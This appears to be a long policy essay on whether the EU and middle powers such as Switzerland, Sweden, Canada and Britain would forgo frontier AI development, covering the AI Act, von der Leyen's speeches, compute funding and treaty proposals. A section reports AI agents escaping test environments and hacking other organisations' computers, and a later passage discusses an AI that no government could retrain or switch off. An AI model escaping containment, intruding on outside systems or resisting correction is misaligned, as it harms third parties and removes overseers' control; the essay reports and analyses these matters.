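In *Normative Power Europe* (2002), the political scientist Ian Manners argued that the EU's most distinctive power is its ability to shape what other countries regard as normal. His main example was the death penalty. EU members had abolished it, required applicant countries to do the same, and campaigned against it in the United States and China, where they had nothing material to gain.

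Applied to AI, this idea suggests that Europe should limit itself first. European diplomats could criticise executions abroad because no member country executed anyone. If European leaders believed that nobody should train AI that people might lose control of, they would have a similar reason to forbid such training in Europe, even before any European company could try it. But European statements about AI have mostly concerned privacy, discrimination and human oversight of decisions, and a company could address all of these concerns while training the most capable model in the world.

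The political scientist Thomas Diez objected in 2005 that calling Europe a normative power gives Europeans a flattering identity by contrasting them with less virtuous outsiders, and can make them less critical of themselves. In AI policy, this habit would make reckless development look like an American or Chinese problem, and a European frontier model could then seem acceptable because it was European.

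Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a more commercial kind of influence in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. If making a separate product for the EU's roughly 450 million people costs more than following EU rules everywhere, a foreign company follows them everywhere, and no European diplomat has to persuade a foreign government. Bradford thinks this happens under five conditions. The market must be large, its officials must be competent, and its politicians must want strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and the company must find it hard to divide its product by region.

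Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. Rules on selling models to Europeans are hard to avoid because the customers are in Europe, but a company that dislikes European rules on training can train its models in Texas. Companies can also treat Europe as a separate market by releasing a model there later or not at all, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

The Brussels effect requires no special restraint from European developers, who only have to meet the same conditions of sale as their foreign competitors. The EU's regulatory power comes from access to its customers, so a ban on training in Europe would not add to it. Strict rules are also politically easier when foreign companies bear most of the cost. So an EU that thought of itself mainly in Bradford's terms could regulate AI strictly and still want a frontier developer of its own.

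### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including frontier AI.

The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or multiplication). A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would therefore just pass the threshold (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵). The developer must notify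 the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most capable. The Commission can add models that used less computing.

Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Commission on systemic risks and model evaluation, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission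 sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

The threshold only determines which duties apply, and none of those duties forbids training. A developer that crosses the threshold this year may train a model a hundred times larger next year if it carries out the assessments and deals with the risks it finds.

The heaviest sanction, an order to withdraw a model from the European market, would nevertheless hurt a European developer more than an American one. An American company could still sell at home and use its model internally. A European company would lose its home market and probably many of its investors, which could end its work at the frontier. The Act therefore gives the Commission a way to restrain a European developer, but the Commission would have to be willing to use it against a company that European governments had probably supported. The Act also exempts AI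 systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that wanted a military model could largely avoid the Act's requirements.

### Does the law apply before a model goes on sale?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Legislators wanted to spare laboratories paperwork for every experiment. But in 2026 some of the most worrying incidents happened inside AI companies, where agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such cases.

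By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argued that the research exemption placed such testing outside the law. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story Reuters also carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

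The Commission has some good replies to the lawyers. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company's computers has affected the real world. Under the Act's preamble, developers should deal with systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the duty to notify the Commission can begin during training. If the agent was running on a model already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be hard to invoke. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, so a company whose agent escaped by accident can argue that it was trying to run a laboratory test.

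If the companies' reading is right, a European laboratory could also train a very capable model and keep it off the market without falling under the Act. This gap matters more as developers use their best models internally for research.

The investigations will show whether the Commission is prepared to confront powerful American companies, and possibly the American government. They are weak evidence of self-restraint, since no European developer stands to lose from them and some might gain.

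### Von der Leyen changes her mind about the frontier

In her September 2025 State of the Union address, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "a European AI is essential for our future independence", as Science|Business reported in *Europe's independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. She promised investment in "gigafactories", very large computing centres where start-ups could train advanced models. In *Resilience 2.0*, heise online interpreted the speech as a commitment to European base models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. Von der Leyen also promised to simplify the EU's digital rules, according to eTrade for all.

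On 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to gain the most value from it, and that the value would come from using AI in factories, hospitals, farming, energy grids, self-driving cars and defence. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from the year before.

She also gave a much darker account of the technology. According to B.T.'s *EU vil sætte tempoet ned og skabe sikker og mere klimavenlig AI* (2026), a Danish report with long passages from the speech, she said that the dangers of self-improving models were becoming clearer and that agents escaping their environments were only the tip of the iceberg. She said the heads of the most advanced companies had called it time to slow down, and argued that Europe should be as clear about this as the people building the technology.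 She offered to bring the major laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier".

Von der Leyen said that Europe need not develop the frontier, but she did not renounce doing so. She proposed no limit on training in Europe and cancelled no project, and in the same speech she counted the gigafactories among the Commission's achievements. The planned meeting was to support the industry's own efforts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, notes that she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies.

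Von der Leyen did not base her argument for slowing down on European identity either. The phrase "pace the frontier" came from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier, and she justified her position by citing the companies' chief executives. If she had been defending a norm that Europeans already held, she could have cited the AI Act, the Parliament or European scientists as her reason. She called the AI Act a crucial part of the guardrails, but she presented it as a response to the danger, not as the reason for her conviction. However, she had already warned about extreme risks in her 2023 address, when she quoted a statement by AI researchers and executives that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2025 speech, which emphasized independence, may have been more of an exception than the 2026 one.

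Some critics thought von der Leyen had let American companies set the terms. Cori Crider, who runs the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she was "not thrilled" to hear Amodei's language copied almost wholesale. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was working with the technology industry to loosen digital rules.

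Others wanted her to go further. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the speech unusually direct but thought the EU still lacked "clear red lines", independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for what to do if nobody could show that a system was under human control. A voluntary limit would need a red line of this kind, describing something that European developers must not build, and the speech did not contain one.

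Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, objected on more practical grounds that working at the frontier builds skills over time, including the skill to evaluate other people's models. She thinks Europe doesn't need to win the race to build the largest models, but needs enough technical depth to keep its strengths in applying AI. A regulator that has never trained a frontier model may struggle to judge whether an American company's safety tests are any good, so Lemke's argument gives even a committed regulator a reason to build one.

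Before the speech, two members of the European Parliament had responded to a former Anthropic researcher's warnings about AI going rogue by saying that Europe had the right law. LaCasse, in *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities*, quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member, who said the EU had "already legislated for exactly this scenario". Brando Benifei, an Italian member who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, wanted full enforcement of the duties on systemic-risk models. The law did come before the chief executives' appeal, but a duty to assess the risks of a self-improving model does not slow the model down unless the Commission orders a change.

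Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members' reactions to the speech were mixed and that sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe. Von der Leyen's answer was partly to promise closer work on AI safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Such cooperation could help those governments evaluate foreign models, but none of them can slow the American companies by limiting its own companies.

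### Looser rules and more computing

The Commission had begun to loosen its digital rules almost a year before the speech. On 19 November 2025 it proposed a package of changes to several digital laws, and the part that amends the AI Act became known as the AI Omnibus. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on this part on 7 May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* (2026), rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The official reason was that technical standards were behind schedule.

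The Omnibus weakens the claim that European leaders treat strict rules as part of who they are. Under pressure from industry, they postponed the central part of the law within two years of adopting it. But they kept it, and they added a ban on systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without consent. The postponement left the Commission's new powers over frontier models in place, so it is better evidence of Europe's attitude to regulation in general than of its attitude to frontier AI.

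The German industrial company Siemens was among those that had pressed for changes to the Act. Weeks after the deal, von der Leyen appointed Siemens's chair, Jim Hagemann Snabe, as the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that critics said the appointment gave industry lobbyists influence over policy.

Snabe's advice at first resembled von der Leyen's speech. In late September he told the commissioners to use AI to raise productivity instead of chasing American and Chinese models, according to Politico's account as reported in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The written proposals he presented on 30 November were more ambitious. They were originally due in March, but he presented them early because AI was advancing so quickly. In *Europe has 12-18 months to catch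 up with US and China* (2026), Euronews reports that warning from Snabe and his call for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.

Most of Snabe's ten proposals concern using AI in industries where Europe is strong, such as health and advanced manufacturing. But The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) reports that one is about developing globally competitive AI models. Another would raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). The proposals are not binding, and the public can comment on them until 22 January 2027. The Commission says it will review them.

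The 15 per cent target would be very hard to reach. *AI preparedness*, a paper by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts Europe's present share of AI computing at 5 per cent. If worldwide capacity grew tenfold by 2030, Europe's would have to grow thirtyfold.

The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple computing capacity within the EU and would increase demand for cloud services under European control. Margarida Silva, a researcher at the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, told Soares and Jahangir that the proposal's publication was the biggest development since the 2025 speech. But Europe has 5 per cent of the world's capacity, and tripling that would raise its share to just under 14 per cent even if the rest of the world built nothing.

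The EU is also funding AI development. Its 19 "AI factories" give researchers and start-ups access to its supercomputers. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that the Commission received 76 responses, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, when it asked who might want to host the much larger gigafactories. In July 2026 the EU opened a call for up to seven of them, with up to €10 billion of public money that it hopes will attract at least €20 billion from private investors. If all seven went ahead on that budget, they would average a little over €4 billion each.

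Gigafactories can serve many purposes, including running models that other people have trained. The Frontier AI Initiative, a Commission programme that coordinates research, infrastructure and safety evaluation, is explicitly intended partly to strengthen Europe's ability to develop highly capable models (OECD's *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026)). The Commission planned it with France and Germany, and Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative* called it the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative before its planned launch in early 2026. The Commission's AI Office is responsible both for enforcing the rules on frontier models and for helping Europe get more frontier AI. In July it published advice from more than 100 experts on how the EU could become more competitive and secure in frontier AI (European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness*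 (2026)).

National leaders have also tried to combine the two aims. At a summit in Dublin in November 2026, they met Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who warns about the technology's dangers. According to Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), they discussed how Europe could build its AI industry while developing the technology responsibly. Sofie Carsten Nielsen of the Confederation of Danish Industry had welcomed the attention to innovation as well as regulation in von der Leyen's speech, and said that Europe needed investment, computing power and data to match the United States and China.

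### Could Europe have built it, and did it choose not to?

Europe as a whole is rich enough to pay for frontier AI. It has excellent universities, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. But Europe has too little computing power to count as having a latent capability, and it is further from the frontier than Sweden was from a nuclear bomb in 1955. A European project would also need 27 governments to agree on who pays and where to build. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, recommends concentrating on guaranteed access to foreign frontier models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

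The EU has not decided against developing frontier AI. Von der Leyen's statement about not needing to develop it came closest to such a decision, but it changed no budget or law, and the Commission kept supporting projects meant to bring European developers closer to the frontier. About ten weeks later, her own envoy called for globally competitive models, so any restraint that depended on her statement would have been brief.

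The remaining possibility is that Europe's regulatory identity caused the lag unintentionally, because strict rules discouraged companies and investors. The dates fit this poorly, since the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began almost three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when American companies were already well ahead. Earlier privacy law and the expectation of further rules may still have discouraged some investment. Bradford herself argues, in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), that other causes matter more: a market still divided by language and national law, too little venture capital, harsh bankruptcy rules, and difficulty attracting foreign talent. The Centre for Future Generations also considers Europe structurally disadvantaged in raising money on the scale that frontier AI requires.

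Europe's position is therefore better explained by its having fallen behind than by a choice to hold back. Embracing that position can still be sensible policy. If European hospitals and factories can buy good models from abroad, spending tens of billions to finish third may be a waste. But this argument depends on value for money, and it would lose its force if training became cheaper or an American government cut off access.

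Organised public pressure has not produced a decision against frontier AI so far, though later polls and protests may matter. The one formal petition on AI governance from the autumn of 2026 appears to be aimed at control over the technology. The European Commission registered this European citizens' initiative, "Creation of a European Digital Space (.IA) for Sovereign AI Governance", on 6 October. Registration means only that the proposal meets the legal conditions. Organisers then have a year to collect a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. If they succeed, the Commission must respond but does not have to propose a law. This makes the procedure much weaker than the Swiss initiative, which forces a binding vote. An initiative against the destruction of video games collected 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the minimum in 24 countries, which shows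 that a technology campaign can succeed.

### If a European company reached the frontier

Europe's behaviour is hard to interpret while it gives up so little by showing restraint. A better test would be a European company that could match the best American models and wanted to train a more dangerous one. If European identity were a source of restraint, the Commission would use its powers against that company, and national governments would accept the loss. Governments would instead ask for exceptions, longer deadlines or a generous reading of the research exemption if Europe had supported restraint only because it had little to lose.

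Something close to this test happened in 2023, when Mistral was a few months old and many in Paris hoped it would become a European rival to OpenAI. In November, near the end of negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had argued against strict rules for such models. The Parliament resisted, and the final law kept binding duties, with the heaviest reserved for models above the computing threshold. President Emmanuel Macron complained afterwards that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

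This episode suggests that different groups defend the two sides of Europe's self-image. National governments with a company to protect wanted looser rules, while members of Parliament insisted on binding ones and partly succeeded. A limit on a European frontier developer would probably divide them in the same way, with much more money at stake.

Internal papers would also help if they showed whether officials rejected a European frontier project because of its dangers or only because of its cost. Researchers could observe a choice sooner at the gigafactories, where the Commission could provide public money on the condition that no one trains self-improving models there. European taxpayers would then be funding computing power whose use their own governments had restricted, at some cost to the companies using it.

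Sweden's history suggests that von der Leyen's statement could have a lasting effect even if it began as an excuse. Disarmament became a national cause in Sweden only after the plans to build a bomb were in trouble, but it helped keep the country from returning to them. European politicians who had promised a rival to the American companies could likewise use "We do not need to develop the frontier" to change position respectably, and might then find it awkward to change back. The statement would have these effects only if they kept repeating it when a European developer had a real chance of catching up.

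## Would neutral states and middle powers choose to abstain?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have stopped companies or laboratories in its own country from training frontier AI. Switzerland, Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom all spend public money on developing AI, and none has said it will stay away from the frontier on principle. Some neutral states and middle powers might still seem likely to be the first to stop this training, because they would give up less than the United States or China, and several take pride in mediating between rivals, writing international rules or campaigning for disarmament.

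### National roles that point both ways

A neutral country could refuse to join the AI race because it stays out of other countries' rivalries, but it also has a reason to build its own model, since it has no allies to lend it one in a crisis. Supporters and opponents of a Swiss nuclear bomb disagreed in the same way about what neutrality required. Other national roles can equally be used to argue for either choice.

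| How the country sees itself | Reason not to build a frontier model | Reason to build one |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Rivals may distrust a host that competes with them | Rivals may take a technically capable host more seriously |
| Rule-maker | A state that asks others to stop should stop first | Officials can't judge models that nobody in the country knows how to make |
| Coalition-builder | Several states can refuse together | Several states can share the cost |
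| Self-reliant state | The money would do more in industries where the country is already strong | A foreign supplier can cut off access |

Governments often claim several of these roles at once. In June 2025 the Swiss communications and foreign ministries asked the Federal Council to hold a global AI summit in Geneva. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of internal papers from the two ministries, cites Switzerland's neutrality, humanitarian tradition and credibility as reasons to hold it there. The ministries also wanted to show off Swiss excellence in AI, and they counted a Swiss language model as a contribution to AI sovereignty. They saw no conflict between hosting the summit as a neutral state and training a model.

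In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together in coalitions. He said Canada was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. A coalition with that aim is more likely to develop AI jointly than to abstain.

### Switzerland has a model and will host a summit

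ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released a language model called Apertus in September 2025. The Swiss AI Initiative's project website, *Apertus*, advertises it as a model "for Sovereign AI" whose data, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are open to anyone. The developers removed personal information from the training data and left out material whose owners had objected. These are real restraints on whose data the model learns from, but a much more capable model could follow the same rules.

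The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³), about two-thirds of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Users downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. Nothing suggests that the developers limited the model for safety reasons. In 2026 they released version 1.5, which follows instructions better and can reason.

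Swiss regulation doesn't limit training either. BAKOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the communications office's report on the options, begins with the great opportunities AI offers the Swiss economy, then turns to legal problems such as transparency. The Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to change Swiss law sector by sector where it can. A draft for public consultation is due by the end of 2026. It will mainly cover public authorities, with some duties for companies, according to BAKOM's deputy director, Thomas Schneider, in *Geneva as a stage* (2026), an interview for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). The plan has no general risk classes. Existing Swiss law has hardly any tools against AI risks to society or the economy as a whole, according to *Schweizer KI Regulierung nimmt Form an*, a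 briefing by the law firm Wenger Vieli.

Switzerland will be most visible as a host. Geneva will hold an AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). The Federal Council (2026) has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. The priorities are prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

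Switzerland's role as a mediator gives it a reason to avoid discussing limits. Schneider says a small country cannot impose its ideas on others, so the organisers will concentrate on topics where they see a chance of the broadest possible agreement. A limit on training frontier models is unlikely to win that agreement as long as Washington resists foreign rules for its companies.

Some members of parliament want the government to take that risk. In the autumn of 2026, Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues proposed using the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. The government shares part of the concern but opposes the motion, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). The government supports another motion, backed by every parliamentary group, that asks for more ambition and money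 for the summit.

In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Gerhard Andrey (2026), a Green politician and one of that motion's sponsors, says Switzerland has a trustworthiness and a tradition of precision that the United States and China lack. He wants Geneva to become the place where countries negotiate rules for the gravest AI risks, as Basel is for rules on important banks. He also wants Switzerland to contribute Apertus and its Alps supercomputer to a "CERN for AI", an international research effort spread over several sites. Andrey sees negotiating limits and building models as parts of the same national role.

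Swiss citizens could force a vote on advanced AI, as they did on nuclear weapons, but no popular initiative on the subject seems to be under way. The closest is the Internet Initiative, whose sponsors have until 3 September 2027 to collect 100,000 signatures. Its official text, Internet-Initiative's *Zum Schutz der Grundrechte und der Demokratie im digitalen Raum* (2026), would require online platforms, search engines and providers of generative AI to protect people's fundamental rights, stop violent content from spreading, and limit the manipulation of democratic decisions, but it would not restrict which models companies can train. The initiative has supporters in six parties, from the Swiss People's Party to the Greens, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative launched for better protection of internet users*. An initiative on AI's gravest risks might therefore also find allies across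 the political spectrum.

A Swiss limit could also reach beyond Apertus. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all employ researchers in Zurich, and Switzerland could forbid those researchers to work there on certain kinds of model. The law would have to cover research as well as computers, because the companies train their models mostly in data centres abroad. Even then, the companies could avoid it by moving the researchers to another country.

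### Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom

Swedish governments have treated AI mainly as an opportunity the country might miss. The 2018 national approach aimed to make Sweden a leader in using AI. In November 2024 a government commission led by the industrialist Carl-Henric Svanberg warned that Sweden was falling behind and made 75 proposals for catching up. In June 2025 Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called for a pause in the EU's AI Act, complaining that its rules were due to take effect before common technical standards existed. Unlike Erlander, who postponed a decision on the bomb, Kristersson wanted to delay regulation while the technology continued.

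Sweden has little frontier development to give up. Its national AI centre, AI Sweden, has trained language models for the Nordic languages, but the largest, with 40 billion parameters, is smaller than Apertus. Sweden has long worked for disarmament, but its governments haven't campaigned for limits on AI, and the country's NATO membership makes it harder for them to do so against American wishes.

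Canada has a stronger research tradition. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both concerned about the dangers of modern AI, did much of their work on it there. In December 2024 the government announced a C$2 billion strategy for computing capacity under Canadian control, and promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. A month earlier it had opened an AI safety institute with C$50 million over five years, a fortieth of the computing budget. A bill to regulate high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025. In June, Canada's first minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

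Abstention would matter most in Britain, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Parliament could ban certain research there even though the company's owner is American. Google would probably move the work abroad, but it might lose time and some experienced researchers. The British government has not proposed such a ban. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it then delayed the bill.

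Britain has instead become good at testing other people's models. Its AI Security Institute examines frontier models, usually with the developers' consent, so its influence depends partly on their goodwill. The institute's Canadian counterpart is a partner in the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The British government's Sovereign AI unit buys stakes in promising companies. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) likens the unit to a venture capital firm and mentions its investment in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Isomorphic is a sister company of Google DeepMind, so even this investment is in a business with an American parent.

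Other middle powers are building more. South Korea runs a competition among domestic groups to develop national models, and eight of its models counted as notable in 2025, compared with 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports these figures and also describes Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that will develop models for robots and factories. None of these countries has renounced frontier AI. Most could not build it alone, and those with some chance of coming close are trying.

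### Influence without a frontier model

Most advice to middle powers assumes that they will stay behind the frontier, but differs on how they can protect themselves. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) begins from the view that nobody can avoid depending on American and Chinese technology. A country can still gain more control over how it uses AI by specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning itself with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several places. A country could follow any of these strategies without training a frontier model, but none requires it to promise that it won't train one.

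Brookings prefers a mixture it calls modular sovereignty, in which middle powers would pool large training runs and computing power while each kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, electricity grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls the system and will pay more for a supplier they trust. The countries would develop AI together but give up on matching the United States.

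Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published a more confrontational plan. It starts from the possibility that American superintelligence will leave other countries economically and militarily helpless. Washington still needs allies to stay ahead of China, so they should demand the same access to frontier AI as American companies and armed forces. They could earn it by hosting secure data centres, buying a lot of AI and investing in its developers. They should also be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses. Much later, they might ask for kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States cut them off.

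The plan's second stage is a fallback in case the United States still seemed about to dominate the world. Middle powers would then call for a pause and insist that any superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this refusal would constrain Washington only if no later government could retrain the system, switch it off or build another, which means permanently handing real power to AI. Forethought advises middle powers against developing frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up, not because it would be wrong. The plan's first stage would help the United States move faster, since American companies would gain customers, investors and data centres.

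Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that want to prevent superintelligence, argue that middle powers lose in every likely outcome of the race to build it. Either superintelligence escapes control, or the superpower that owns it can do as it likes with everyone else, including its allies. They propose that middle powers use their influence to stop the race by signing a treaty to prevent superintelligence, with inspections, and pressing others to join. Members would stop exporting AI hardware to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of AI services from them. If one of those countries continued dangerous research, members would escalate from sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence.

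The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. The population requirement is harder to meet, because the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have well over 20 per cent of output but only about 9 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. They would need India to join, or a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Those countries have their own hopes for AI and weaker ties to the European campaigners who favour such a treaty.

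### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about AI strategy, praises Conjecture and ControlAI in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* for being honest about how much force their goal would require, but he thinks the need for that much force shows the goal can't be achieved. He sees no way that an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy, because the subject is too polarised, resisting foreigners is popular with voters, and Washington regards control over its own AI industry as essential.

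The coalition would also be fragile, because its members would have to risk everything together, and any one of them could gain a great deal by leaving and making its own deal with the United States. Leicht calls using supply-chain leverage "economically suicidal". Even discussing such plans is harmful, because Americans can dismiss AI safety as a foreign attempt to regulate them without their votes. Leicht would rather safety experts in middle powers worked on defences against misuse and on keeping their countries prosperous.

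Recent American behaviour supports much of this. Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led group of 24 signatories that cooperates on AI supply chains and includes Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to Brookings, the letter says recipients cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The State Department may never have sent the letter, and the immediate target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the same wording would also cover a treaty against superintelligence.

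The argument is less convincing as a prediction for all circumstances. Leicht treats American opposition as more or less permanent, but a serious accident or a shift in American voters' views could change it. He concedes that desperate middle powers might use their leverage even if doing so were ruinous for them, and that a stronger group of them could one day influence development again. Conjecture and ControlAI would reply that waiting is dangerous, because a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence may accept any temporary loss to get there.

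### The price of building instead

Leicht also estimates that it would cost middle powers about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model, and he expects that figure to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The project would need about three million advanced chips. The ideal partners would be the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan.

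Those partners could afford the project, which at $125 billion a year would take about a third of one per cent of their combined output. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. But $500 billion is about half of Switzerland's annual output and about three-quarters of Sweden's, so neither country could do it alone. Existing projects are much smaller. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 chips, less than one per cent of Leicht's number, although they are of a newer type. If private investors contribute as much as the Commission hopes, the EU's gigafactories would have funding equal to about 7 per cent of the $500 billion.

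Politics is the greater obstacle. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a product with no obvious buyers. The United States could block chip sales, withhold the AI coding tools that engineers now rely on, or retaliate over trade and intelligence. Leicht suggests threatening to hold back Dutch chip-making machines and South Korean memory chips in return, but thinks the project probably won't happen.

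Because the price is rising, postponing a frontier project also comes close to abstaining, even if the government never describes it that way. Sweden's delays kept its nuclear option open, but a middle power that put off a frontier project for two years would, on Leicht's figures, face a bill of about $900 billion, and its rivals would be further ahead.

### What abstention by a country behind the frontier could change

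Setting an example is the simplest way abstention might work, but also the weakest if the country couldn't have built the technology anyway. Middle powers have tried leading by example on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea helped start a series of summits on its responsible use, and more than 60 states endorsed the results in 2023 and 2024. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states attending in 2026 signed the final declaration, and that neither the United States nor China signed. Governments feared falling behind competitors that accepted no limits, and some were unsure how their relations with the two great powers would develop. If a voluntary declaration loses support for these reasons, a promise not to train frontier models would have trouble attracting followers.

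A country's decision to abstain would influence others more if the country had to give something up. British restrictions on Google DeepMind's most dangerous research would attract attention in Washington and Beijing because work would have to stop or move, whereas a Swiss declaration that Apertus will never reach the frontier would not attract attention because it would not disrupt any work.

Countries that supply the AI industry have more direct influence. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and Japan supplies important materials. Their leverage comes from their ability to refuse sales, so they would have it whether or not they built frontier models. Abstaining might still make their demands more believable. A government that asked American companies to stop while it trained a rival model would seem to be seeking a commercial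 advantage.

Supply cuts have worked against customers with few alternatives, as when a cancelled Canadian uranium contract set back Switzerland's reactor plans. They work less well against a determined industrial country. Liu recounts that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea developed its own suppliers. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies produce with American technology, which Washington could use to retaliate. Ariga suggests a milder use of the suppliers' position, in which Pax Silica members would buy only AI that meets shared standards for testing, documentation and incident reporting. This could make models safer and would be far easier to agree on, but it would not stop anyone from training them.

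Most middle powers are too small to influence developers through their own markets, because a company can leave. The EU's market is large enough, but the EU can set conditions for foreign models without giving up European ones. If the conditions became expensive, Leicht expects the companies to ask the American government for help.

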